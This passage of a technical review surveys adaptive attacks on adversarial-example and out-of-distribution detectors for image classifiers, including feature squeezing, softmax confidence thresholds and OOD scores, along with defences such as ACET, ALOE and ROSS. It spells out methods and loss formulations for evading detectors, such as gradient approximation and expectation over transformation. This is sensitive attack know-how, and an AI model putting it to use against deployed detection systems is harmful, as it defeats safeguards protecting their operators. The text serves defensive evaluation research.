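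Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only requests another photograph, 4,995 false alarms may be tolerable. If a person has to investigate every alarm, they will find about 59 harmless images for each attack and may soon stop looking carefully.

A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack, so an online service can learn more by counting each client's alarms. In the original tests, the detectors also flagged between 20% and 25% of attacks that failed to fool the classifier. A client who sends 100 failed attacks would set off more than 20 alarms, while an ordinary client sending 100 images would set off about 5. But a legitimate client whose images are all dark or grainy might also set off many alarms, since squeezing may disturb all of the images in the same way.

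### The extra model runs

For every input, the detector runs the classifier once on the original image and once on each squeezed copy, as a diagram in the slides by Xu and colleagues shows. This means three runs for the MNIST detector and four for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors, while the softmax detector needs only the run that produces the label. Squeezing also takes some time, particularly non-local smoothing, which searches for similar patches around every pixel.

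The runs are independent, so a system with spare hardware can do them in parallel with little delay, though it still performs all the computation. Running the squeezers one at a time and stopping at the first score above the threshold saves very little computation, because the detector must run every squeezer before it can accept an image, and it accepts about 95% of legitimate images.

Dropping squeezers saves more computation. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone needs two model runs and detected 83.6% of the adversarial examples, while the full set needs four and detected 84.5%. The extra runs improved detection more on the other two datasets, where going from the best single squeezer to the joint detector raised the detection rate from 81.6% to 85.9% on ImageNet and from 90.3% to 98.2% on MNIST.

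## Testing feature squeezing against stronger and adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows about the squeezing detector must find an image that the classifier mislabels and whose joint score, the largest of the squeezers' scores, does not exceed the threshold.

The second condition is loose for colour photographs. With a threshold of 1.1402, the CIFAR-10 detector accepts an image even if squeezing reduces the wrong class's probability from 1.00 to 0.43. The MNIST detector is far stricter, with a threshold of 0.0029.

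An attacker can also get past the CIFAR-10 detector with an image that barely crosses into the wrong class. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class 0.55 and the right class 0.45, and squeezing then raises the right class to 1.00. Each probability changes by 0.55, so the score is 1.10 and the detector accepts the image. Squeezing has undone the attack, but the system still returns the wrong label because it uses the prediction for the unsqueezed image.

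### An attack that includes the squeezers

In 2017, He et al. attacked an early version of the detector, using code and details that Xu et al. had shared with them. This version had two squeezers, colour rounding and a 2 × 2 median filter. It measured the distance between each pair of predictions for the original, rounded and smoothed images, and used the largest distance as the score.

The attack builds on the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. They first attacked one squeezer at a time, looking for images that the classifier would still get wrong after squeezing. The median filter was easier to attack than rounding, because they could build it into the network and compute gradients through it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the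 gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. They therefore ran the search without rounding, but after every step they checked whether the classifier got a rounded copy of the image wrong. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

For the full detector, they ran two copies of the classifier in parallel, one on the image and one on its smoothed copy, and used the gradients from both in the search. They again omitted rounding when computing the gradient but included it when computing the score, and they kept only images that scored below 0.3076. According to Xu and colleagues, the loss also penalized the distance between the predictions.

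The attacks in this table succeeded on every image tried. The figures are average L2 distances from the original.

| Defence attacked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter hardly hindered the attacker, although it accounted for most of the detection in the static tests on CIFAR-10. A larger filter even helped the attacker. With a 5 × 5 window on MNIST, the attack needed an average distance of 0.612, less than half of what it needed with no filter.

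The detector forced the attack to make changes about three times as large on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 changes were still small. An L2 distance of 0.601 spread over an image's 3,072 colour values is a typical change of about 0.011 per value, or 3 levels out of 255. On MNIST, a distance of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 black pixels white.

Fooling the CIFAR-10 detector took smaller changes than fooling rounding alone, which is odd because most of the images that fooled the detector would also have fooled rounding. The search against rounding alone was probably inefficient because it had no gradient from any squeezed copy. The figure of 0.945 therefore probably overstates how much protection rounding gives.

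The adversarial photographs scored 0.168 on average, lower than the 0.225 for the legitimate ones. These averages can mislead because a few legitimate photographs score very high. But 0.168 is also far below 1.1402, the threshold that Xu and colleagues later needed to keep false positives under 5%.

### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues adapted the attack code and ran it on their final MNIST detector, using the same 100 digits as in their static tests. The table gives the share of digits on which the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector.

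| Test on MNIST | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounding, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed rounding, changes clipped to 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random rounding, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random rounding, attack on three cutoffs, no limit | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

They attribute the drop from 100% to 68% to a different MNIST classifier and to the lower threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The threshold must matter a great deal, because the final detector would have caught most of the digits in the earlier attack. Their average score was 0.209, about 70 times the new threshold.

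This reply doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where the final threshold is looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues used. The final detector there does add a third squeezer, non-local smoothing, but Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on it or on their ImageNet detector because the attack uses TensorFlow and they had no TensorFlow version of that filter. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which compares squeezing with another detector, points out that Xu and colleagues' tests against informed attackers cover only MNIST.

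#### Limiting the size of the change

Xu and colleagues also object that the attack may change any pixel by any amount. In the digits that fooled the final detector, the largest change to a pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89 on a scale of 0 to 1, and many of the digits look strange. Xu and colleagues therefore clipped every change to various limits and measured the success rate again. With a limit of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, at most 1% of the attacks still worked.

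Clipping a finished attack is a weak test of what an attacker could do within the limit. It cuts the changes of 0.8 that the attack relies on to 0.3 and doesn't search for alternatives, whereas PGD would search for the most effective changes within the limit. The 1% figure shows only that these particular images fail when clipped, and other images within the limit could still succeed.

Even 68% is suspiciously low. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, and that if it doesn't, the attack needs improving. With no limit, an attacker could replace an image of a 3 with a real image of a 7, and the MNIST detector would accept about 96% of such images. The 24% success rate for the hardest goal therefore reflects how often the search failed to find an input that would work.

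The detector may still be fairly robust on MNIST at a limit of 0.3, because changes of that size can't alter the rounded value of most pixels. The attacker can change the rounded copy only through the few grey pixels at the edges of strokes, so the classifier usually labels that copy correctly and the score exceeds 0.0029. The protection is incomplete, because BIM left 13% of digits misclassified after rounding in the static tests, even though it didn't target the rounded copy. An attack that concentrated on the grey pixels might succeed more than 1% of the time.

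Colour photographs do not have this protection. At 5 bits, the levels are 0.032 apart, so a change of 8/255 (0.031) can move nearly every colour value to the next level.

Xu and colleagues add that the adaptive attack is slow, taking about 20 seconds per digit, 60 times longer than the ordinary CW attack. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument. They argue that a system is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but works equally well.

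#### Making the rounding random

An attacker has to know the exact squeezing operation to search for inputs that defeat it, so Xu and colleagues tried making the operation unpredictable. The detector drew its rounding cutoff from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of always using 0.5. The success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong class fell from 68% to 17%.

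They then let the attacker search for images that would work at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. This brought the success rate back up to 46.5%. For the least likely class it reached 28.5%, slightly above the 24% against the fixed detector. The attack also had to change the images more, with the average L2 distance for any wrong class rising from 2.80 to 3.63. Xu and colleagues describe many of the images as unrecognisable or suspicious.

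Randomizing the cutoff also has a drawback if clients can resubmit an image. An image that fails once may pass later because each submission gets a new cutoff, although repeated alarms could expose the client.

### Attacking steps that have no gradient

Squeezing seemed to have an advantage over detectors made entirely of smooth operations. Xu and colleagues note that MagNet, which uses autoencoders, lets gradients pass through the whole system and is therefore an easy target for an attacker with full access. Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack systems that lack this property. They call their method backward pass differentiable approximation, and for a squeezer it works as follows:

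1. Squeeze the current image with the real squeezer, run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the squeezed image.
3. Use that gradient to change the unsqueezed image, as if the squeezer had returned its input unaltered.

If s is the squeezer and f is the classifier's loss, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at s(x)

Treating a squeezer's slope as 1 everywhere works because the squeezer's output closely resembles its input. Rounding is flat between its jumps, but the rounded value goes from 0 to 1 as the pixel does, so the average slope is 1. The approximation is wrong at each point, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. The attack usually needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

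The attack still has to use the real squeezer in the forward step. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, their attacks became many times less effective or failed. When squeezing changes the input more, an attacker can use a different smooth approximation for the backward step. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes a version that trains a neural network to imitate the transformation.

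Attacking random squeezers requires one more technique, expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker draws several random settings, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. Drawing new settings each time keeps the image from working against only a few of them. Athalye and colleagues tested this on a defence that randomly resizes and pads images. When its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, the classifier kept an accuracy of 32.8%. Averaging over new draws reduced that to 0% with changes of at most 0.031. The three cutoffs in the MNIST test are also a small fixed set, so an attacker could probably exceed the 46.5% success rate against random rounding.

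Athalye and colleagues also attacked colour rounding directly. They tested five image transformations that other researchers had proposed as defences, including rounding and JPEG compression, applied before an ImageNet classifier. Their attacks produced the chosen wrong label on every image, and accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest transformation, at a root-mean-square change of 0.05. The result shows that rounding can't hide the gradient. But these systems classified only the transformed image and had no detector, so it doesn't show that an attacker can satisfy the wrong-label condition and the score condition together.

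### An adaptive attack on all three squeezers

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested that combination on photographs. They were proposing a detector of their own and attacked feature squeezing for comparison, with rounding, median smoothing and non-local smoothing all in place. Writing h for the classifier's probabilities, t for the wrong class the attacker wants and s₁ to s₃ for the squeezers, their attack minimises

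loss(x′) = cross-entropy(h(x′), t) + Σᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(sᵢ(x′))‖₁

The first term is low when the classifier gives the wrong class a high probability. The rest is the sum of the three squeezers' scores, so the attack also lowers the quantities the detector measures. The attack approximates the gradients for rounding and non-local smoothing. Yu and colleagues also ran a version that replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin from the CW attack.

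They used 1,000 images from each dataset and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the detection rates.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Cross-entropy attack | CW-margin attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 10% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 20% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 10% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
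| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 20% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

When the attacker ignored feature squeezing, it detected 89.2% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 10%. Against the adaptive attack, every detection rate in the table is below the false positive rate, so rejecting images at random at that same rate would have caught more attacks.

Doubling the detector's false positive rate on ImageNet to 20% would catch almost no additional attacks on ResNet-101, but it would reject another tenth of all legitimate images.

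These results fill the gap that Xu and colleagues left on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though with different classifiers. They don't settle the dispute about the size of the changes, because a limit of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the usual limit for photographs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it often produces noticeable distortion.

### Stronger versions of ordinary attacks

An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, kept the attacks static and only increased their strength. They used the classifiers, squeezers and thresholds of the final MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, with 100 random test images from each dataset.

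For CW, they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead in the logits. This table gives the success rate against the CIFAR-10 detector, and then the average size of the changes for the untargeted attack.

| κ | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class | L2 distance | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
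| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

The first row agrees with the original tests, in which the detector caught nearly all CW examples at a κ of 10. Those tests included only targeted CW attacks, which aim for a specific wrong class. An untargeted attack with the same κ succeeded on about a third of the images. The near-perfect detection of CW therefore depended on both a low κ and targeted attacks.

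Sharma and Chen also strengthened iterated FGSM, the attack called BIM in the earlier tests. The original CIFAR-10 test allowed changes of up to 0.008, and the detector caught 55% of the successful examples. When the limit was raised to 0.07, or about 18/255, every untargeted attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Targeted attacks also succeeded every time, but needed a limit of 0.3.

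MNIST was harder. Iterated FGSM achieved its best results only at a limit of 0.9 or more, and Sharma and Chen accept that the distortion is clear. Untargeted CW succeeded on 15% of digits at a κ of 20 and on 87% at 40. They did better with EAD, a variant of CW that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes:

c · f(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here f is the same logit penalty as in CW, and β sets the weight of the new term, which favours larger changes to fewer pixels. At a κ of 20, EAD succeeded on 80% of digits, with an L2 distance of 2.77 compared with 2.47 for CW. Its largest pixel changes averaged 0.92. Changes that large can cross the 1-bit cutoff, which probably explains much of EAD's advantage.

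### Do visible changes count?

He and colleagues call an L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST very small, while Xu and colleagues call many of the images from the same kind of attack suspicious or unrecognisable. Sharma and Chen describe their EAD digits as minimally distorted. All three judgments rest on sample images, and distance measures don't resolve the disagreement. For example, a digit with a few added white specks has an L∞ distance close to 1, far above the usual limit of 0.3, but a person can still read it easily.

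The objection from Xu and colleagues has some merit on MNIST. Every attack that reliably beat the final detector made some very large pixel changes, and rounding explains why smaller ones would often fail. If the attacker must keep pixel changes within 0.3, these experiments don't show that squeezing fails.

The objection is much weaker for photographs, because ordinary attacks already succeed within the usual limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* reports that PGD at this limit cut its CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 0.8%. Squeezing caught only 8% of the successful examples, so roughly nine in ten attacked images were misclassified and went undetected. Yu and colleagues also ran static attacks on ImageNet at a limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. At a false positive rate of 5%, squeezing detected 66.9% of the examples from the cross-entropy attack but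 only 30.4% of those from the CW-margin attack.

An adaptive attacker can also use a static attack, so the detection rate against the best adaptive attack can't be higher than the lowest static rate for the same classifier, limit and false positive rate. On that ImageNet classifier, squeezing would detect at most about 30% of the examples from an attacker who chose the better method, even if adapting to the detector gave no further advantage.

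The size of a change also matters less when no person sees the image. An autonomous drone or an automatic upload filter may act on an obviously distorted image just as it would on a clean one. The attacker may not need to start from a legitimate image either, since an L∞ limit restricts only how far the altered image can be from the starting image. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, altered OOD images so that the classifier would assign them to a chosen class. These images evaded feature squeezing in close to 100% of cases, about the same rate as altered images from the classifier's own dataset.

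#### What an adaptive test at the usual limit requires

Static results give only an upper limit on the detection rate, so an adaptive attack at 8/255 would still be informative. Yu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks at 0.03, but only against their own detector. Newer work often has the same imbalance. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses feature squeezing as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and reports that it classified images as clean or adversarial with 86.0% accuracy for CW and 60.9% for FGSM. Those attacks were static, and the paper's adaptive attacks target only the new detector, so the comparison can't show how much more resistant that detector is than feature squeezing to an informed attacker.

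*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which tests a different detector, provides a model for the missing experiment. It minimises

−L(x + δ, y) + λ · score(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel change δ within 8/255. L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, so lowering the first term pushes the classifier towards a mistake. The second term lowers the detection score, and λ sets its weight. Gradient approximation lets the attack work through the whole system. An attack counts as a joint success only if the classifier gets the image wrong and the score doesn't exceed the threshold.

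For feature squeezing, the score would be the largest of the squeezers' distances. A tester would try several values of λ, because a high value can produce images that pass the detector but keep the correct label, and a low one can produce images that are misclassified but detected. If the squeezers are random, each attack step should average over new random draws.

*A Few Large Shifts* also runs SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, with 1,000 queries to the classifier per image. This checks whether the gradient-based attack failed only because its gradients were poor. SimBA uses only the classifier's output, so a version adapted to feature squeezing would also need to query the detection score. If it succeeded where the gradient-based attack failed, the tester would have to improve the gradient approximation before attributing that failure to the detector.

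## Testing softmax confidence against deliberate attack

Rejecting low-confidence inputs catches adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs only if the model assigns them low confidence. An attack can produce a high-confidence adversarial image even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector, because changing an image so that the model misclassifies it raises the probability of the wrong class.

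### Adversarial examples with high confidence

When Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing, they also recorded the average probability that each classifier gave to its wrong answers. The table compares those averages with each classifier's average confidence on legitimate test images. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class and the second is for attacks aimed at the least likely class.

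| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate images | 99.4% | 92.2% | 75.5% |
| FGSM | 93.9% | 84.9% | 64.0% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 73.5% | 79.6% |
| CW L2 | 99.2% / 99.99% | 97.9% / 97.4% | 76.3% / 76.0% |
| CW L∞ | 99.99% / 99.98% | 98.2% / 97.8% | 90.3% / 81.4% |
| JSMA | 74.5% / 74.8% | 43.3% / 39.8% | not tested |

Much of the variation comes from where each attack stops. JSMA stops as soon as its target class leads, and with ten classes a probability of 40% can be enough. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The top two classes are tied where the label changes, so neither can exceed 50% there, and an average confidence of 73.5% means that DeepFool's images lie somewhat beyond that point. A confidence threshold could catch many of these CIFAR-10 examples. But the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) requires the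 wrong class to lead by a margin, and its examples had higher average confidence than legitimate photographs. A threshold high enough to catch them would also reject many legitimate photographs.

On ImageNet, even DeepFool, which stops near the decision boundary, escapes detection by softmax confidence. The classifier is often unsure about legitimate photographs, so its average confidence of 79.6% on DeepFool's images is above normal.

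Adding a confidence threshold to feature squeezing would do little to catch the adversarial examples that squeezing misses. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, squeezing missed many BIM examples, and the classifier was more confident on BIM examples than on legitimate images.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measures the effect on detection using 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers and a PGD attack that did not target the detector. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for telling clean images from attacked ones was 37.0% at an ε of 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. At the largest ε, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98 of every 100 pairs of one clean and one attacked image. The energy score did no better. On the same classifiers, the MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 89.0%, so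 good detection of natural OOD inputs does not imply good detection of adversarial ones.

With an AUROC of 2.3%, reversing the detector to reject inputs with unusually high confidence would work against this particular attack. But an attacker can choose the confidence of an adversarial example, and would defeat both versions of the detector by stopping PGD once the wrong class reaches a score typical of legitimate inputs.

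The attacked images did differ from clean ones in how far their predictions changed under six mild alterations, such as blur and a small rotation. A score based on this change had AUROCs of 83%, 80% and 73% at the three values of ε. When the attack at 8/255 also penalised this change, the AUROC fell to 67%, and 86% of the attacks still changed the label. A heavier penalty lowered the AUROC to 5%, but only 9% of the attacks then changed the label. The attack used only 20 steps and one form of loss, so a stronger one might both change the label and evade detection.

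#### The specialists ensemble

Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné tried to make low confidence a more dependable sign of attack by combining many classifiers. Their "specialists+1" ensemble has one generalist trained on all the classes and two specialists for each class. One specialist is trained only on the classes most often confused with that class under FGSM attack, and the other is trained on the remaining classes. For ten classes, the ensemble has 21 networks.

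If the generalist and every specialist that covers a class all vote for that class, the system averages their probabilities. Otherwise at least one network must be wrong, and the system averages the probabilities of all 21 networks, which usually gives a low confidence. An attacker therefore has to fool many networks at once. The ensemble lowered the confidence of adversarial examples from several static attacks.

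He et al. attacked the ensemble on MNIST with the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They replaced the single penalty for missing the target class with a sum of penalties, one for each network that can output that class. They chose target classes at random and kept only adversarial images that the ensemble classified with confidence above 0.999708, its average on legitimate digits. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average L2 distance of 3.87. Fooling a single classifier at its own average confidence on legitimate digits took a distance of 3.65, so adding 20 networks made the necessary changes only 6% larger.

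A few low-confidence digits reduce the average confidence on legitimate inputs, so an operator might be able to set a threshold higher than 0.999708. The attacker could respond by requiring a larger margin.

### High confidence far from the training data

An attacker who only wants a confident answer doesn't need to start from a legitimate image. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed this in 2015 with "fooling images", which networks classify with high confidence even though people can't recognise anything in them. An evolutionary search can produce these images by making random changes and keeping the versions that raise the network's confidence.

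Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such inputs exist for almost any network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. The proof makes precise the earlier point that confidence tends to grow along a straight line away from the data:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
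2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path can't return to a region after leaving it, and it must eventually stay in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x therefore leads every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

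The result holds for almost every x unless two classes have identical slopes in a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

Take a network with a single number x as its input, two classes, and training data between 0 and 4. Let its logits be

z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = 2 · max(0, x − 1)

The network predicts class 1 for inputs between 0 and 2 and class 2 for inputs above 2. For any x above 1, the class 2 logit minus the class 1 logit is x − 2. At x = 3, which is inside the training range, this difference is 1 and the MSP is 0.73. The MSP is highest outside the training range, which ends at x = 4. It is 0.98 at x = 6 and 0.99995 at x = 12.

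With temperature scaling, the MSP still approaches 1, but farther from the data. At a temperature of 10, the MSP at x = 12 drops to 0.73, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 102. The maximum logit also fails, since it rises from 4 at x = 3 to 22 at x = 12. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples. Far from the data, those networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities.

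Images have a limited range of brightness, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem doesn't directly apply. Hein and colleagues tested how much scaling it takes in practice by multiplying random noise by a growing α until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%.

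Hein and colleagues started from smoothed noise and used projected gradient descent (PGD), with an ε of 0.3, to raise the classifier's confidence. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for telling such noise from CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 82.7% to 3.5%, and on MNIST it fell from 99.8% to 3.1%. An ε of 0.3 is large for a photograph, but the altered images still looked like noise.

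### Attacks on OOD detectors

OOD detection faces attacks in two directions. If s is the detection score, with high values for familiar inputs, an attacker with an OOD input searches for

the δ that maximises s(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε

and the detector then accepts something it should have rejected. An attacker can also start from a legitimate input and minimise s, which makes the system refuse it. Both searches use the same gradient methods as before, with the detection score in place of the classifier's loss.

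Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the strongest detectors of the time. The main classifier was a large vision transformer, pretrained on a large image collection and then trained on CIFAR-100. The detectors had to recognise CIFAR-10 images as OOD, a task on which people reach an AUROC of about 96%. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images to look in-distribution, using 30 small gradient-sign steps, and measured the AUROC when each pixel value could change by at most one brightness level (ε = 1/255).

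| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

The MSP was the weakest of the three scores on the transformer, but CLIP, which also had the names of the OOD classes, did even worse. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 originals and attacked the enlarged versions. This may have helped the attacker, because the enlarged images have 144 times as many values to adjust. Fort found that using lower resolutions and averaging the scores of several detectors each made detection harder to fool.

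The relative Mahalanobis score's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. A thirty-step attack is fairly weak, and a stronger one could lower the score's AUROC further.

#### Larger changes and attacks in both directions

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran 40-step PGD attacks in both directions on ResNet-18 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark. In the benchmark results of Zhang and colleagues, the MSP's AUROC without an attack is between 88% and 91% for CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs under attack, averaged over the OOD datasets:

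| Detector | Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | OOD score raised | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| MSP | Legitimate score lowered | 68.4% | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Energy | OOD score raised | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| Energy | Legitimate score lowered | 72.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% |
| ODIN | OOD score raised | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| ODIN | Legitimate score lowered | 69.1% | 50.4% | 24.8% |
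| ROSS with MSP | OOD score raised | 77.7% | 70.0% | 52.7% |
| ROSS with MSP | Legitimate score lowered | 77.7% | 69.7% | 52.3% |

The choice among the three ordinary scores matters for natural OOD inputs but hardly matters under attack. At a false positive rate of 5%, the MSP caught 7.4% of the altered OOD images at 2/255, 0.7% at 4/255 and 0.01% at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, raising the OOD scores lowered the MSP's AUROC from about 80% to 43.1%, 21.8% and 5.7%.

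Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which adds random noise to an input 25 times, takes the median of the 25 scores, and gives a bonus to inputs with a high median and little variation between scores. It needs no retraining, but it must run the classifier 25 times. It is also somewhat worse at ordinary detection. When built on GEN, another score computed from the classifier's probabilities, it had an AUROC of 84.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests, several points below the benchmark figures for plain MSP. Adding more noise makes ROSS harder to attack but lowers this AUROC further.

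The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the underlying score, such as the MSP, not the gradient of the full ROSS score. An attacker might do better by averaging gradients over the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did against random transformations. The ROSS figures are therefore upper limits on its performance under attack, and at 8/255 they are already close to chance.

Similar weaknesses in testing made other defences look better than they were. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that some researchers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Others had used changes of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, or had not altered the legitimate images. When Azizmalayeri's team attacked the detection scores with PGD at 8/255, altering both legitimate and OOD images, almost all the defences did worse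 than random guessing.

#### Should a detector accept altered legitimate images?

Researchers disagree about whether lowering the score of a legitimate image counts as a failure. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that a small change doesn't alter what an image shows, so a detector should treat the changed image like the original. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) test only altered OOD inputs. They argue that some altered legitimate images are so unusual that rejecting them is reasonable, and that making a classifier robust around legitimate images reduces its accuracy.

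An attacker can try to make a detector accept foreign inputs or reject normal ones, and whether both attacks need testing depends on the system. If a person reviews every rejected image, an attacker who can trigger rejections at will can waste that person's time. If a vehicle stops when it meets an unfamiliar input, the same attack can halt it. Both attacks need testing for these systems. But a system that only has to avoid acting on foreign inputs can treat a rejection as safe, so testing whether an attacker can get foreign inputs accepted may be enough.

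### Training on attacked outliers

Training a classifier to have low confidence on unaltered outliers, as Outlier Exposure does, gives little protection against deliberate attack. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise, and its AUROC on ordinary noise rose to 100%. On noise altered by PGD, its AUROC was 3.2%, no better than without this training.

They then trained on the worst case near each noise image:

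loss = CE(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of log MSP(u)

Here x is a training image with label y, z is a noise image, and λ sets the weight of the second term. At each step, PGD searches near z for the image u with the highest confidence, and training then lowers the network's confidence on u. This method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), raised the AUROC on altered noise to 99.9%.

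ACET had little effect on accuracy. The error rate went from 8.9% to 8.4% on CIFAR-10, from 32.0% to 32.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 0.51% to 0.66% on MNIST. Training takes much longer, though, because each noise image needs a 40-step attack.

ACET's protection doesn't extend far beyond noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC stayed at about 85% for natural OOD images from CIFAR-100. It rose from 3.4% to 51.2% for adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 photographs with an ε of 0.1, but that is still close to chance. ACET also didn't remove the scaling problem, although it raised the median α at which the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45.

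*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a broader version called ALOE, which attacks both legitimate images and real outlier images during training. The network learns to label the legitimate images correctly and to assign equal probability to every class for the outliers. Training on attacked legitimate images generally makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that this also harms ordinary OOD detection. Their PGD attack at 8/255 still shifted ALOE's scores drastically.

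Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose training a separate network to distinguish legitimate inputs from OOD ones. The network takes features from a classifier already trained to resist attacks, and it learns from attacked legitimate images, attacked outliers and artificial outliers from a generator. It resisted attacks much better than earlier methods while keeping a high AUROC on unaltered images. They use a two-dimensional example to show why the problem remains hard. Attacking legitimate points during training widens the region that the detector accepts, whereas attacking outliers shrinks it. Where the two kinds of point lie close together, training against attacks on one kind therefore makes the detector more vulnerable to attacks on the other.

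### Certified limits on confidence

An attack gives only a lower bound on a detector's weakness, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead compute an upper bound on the confidence anywhere within ε of a given OOD input.

Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range from x − ε to x + ε and passes the ranges through the network. For a layer with weights W and offset b, the upper end of the output range before the ReLU is

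upper output = W⁺ · upper input + W⁻ · lower input + b

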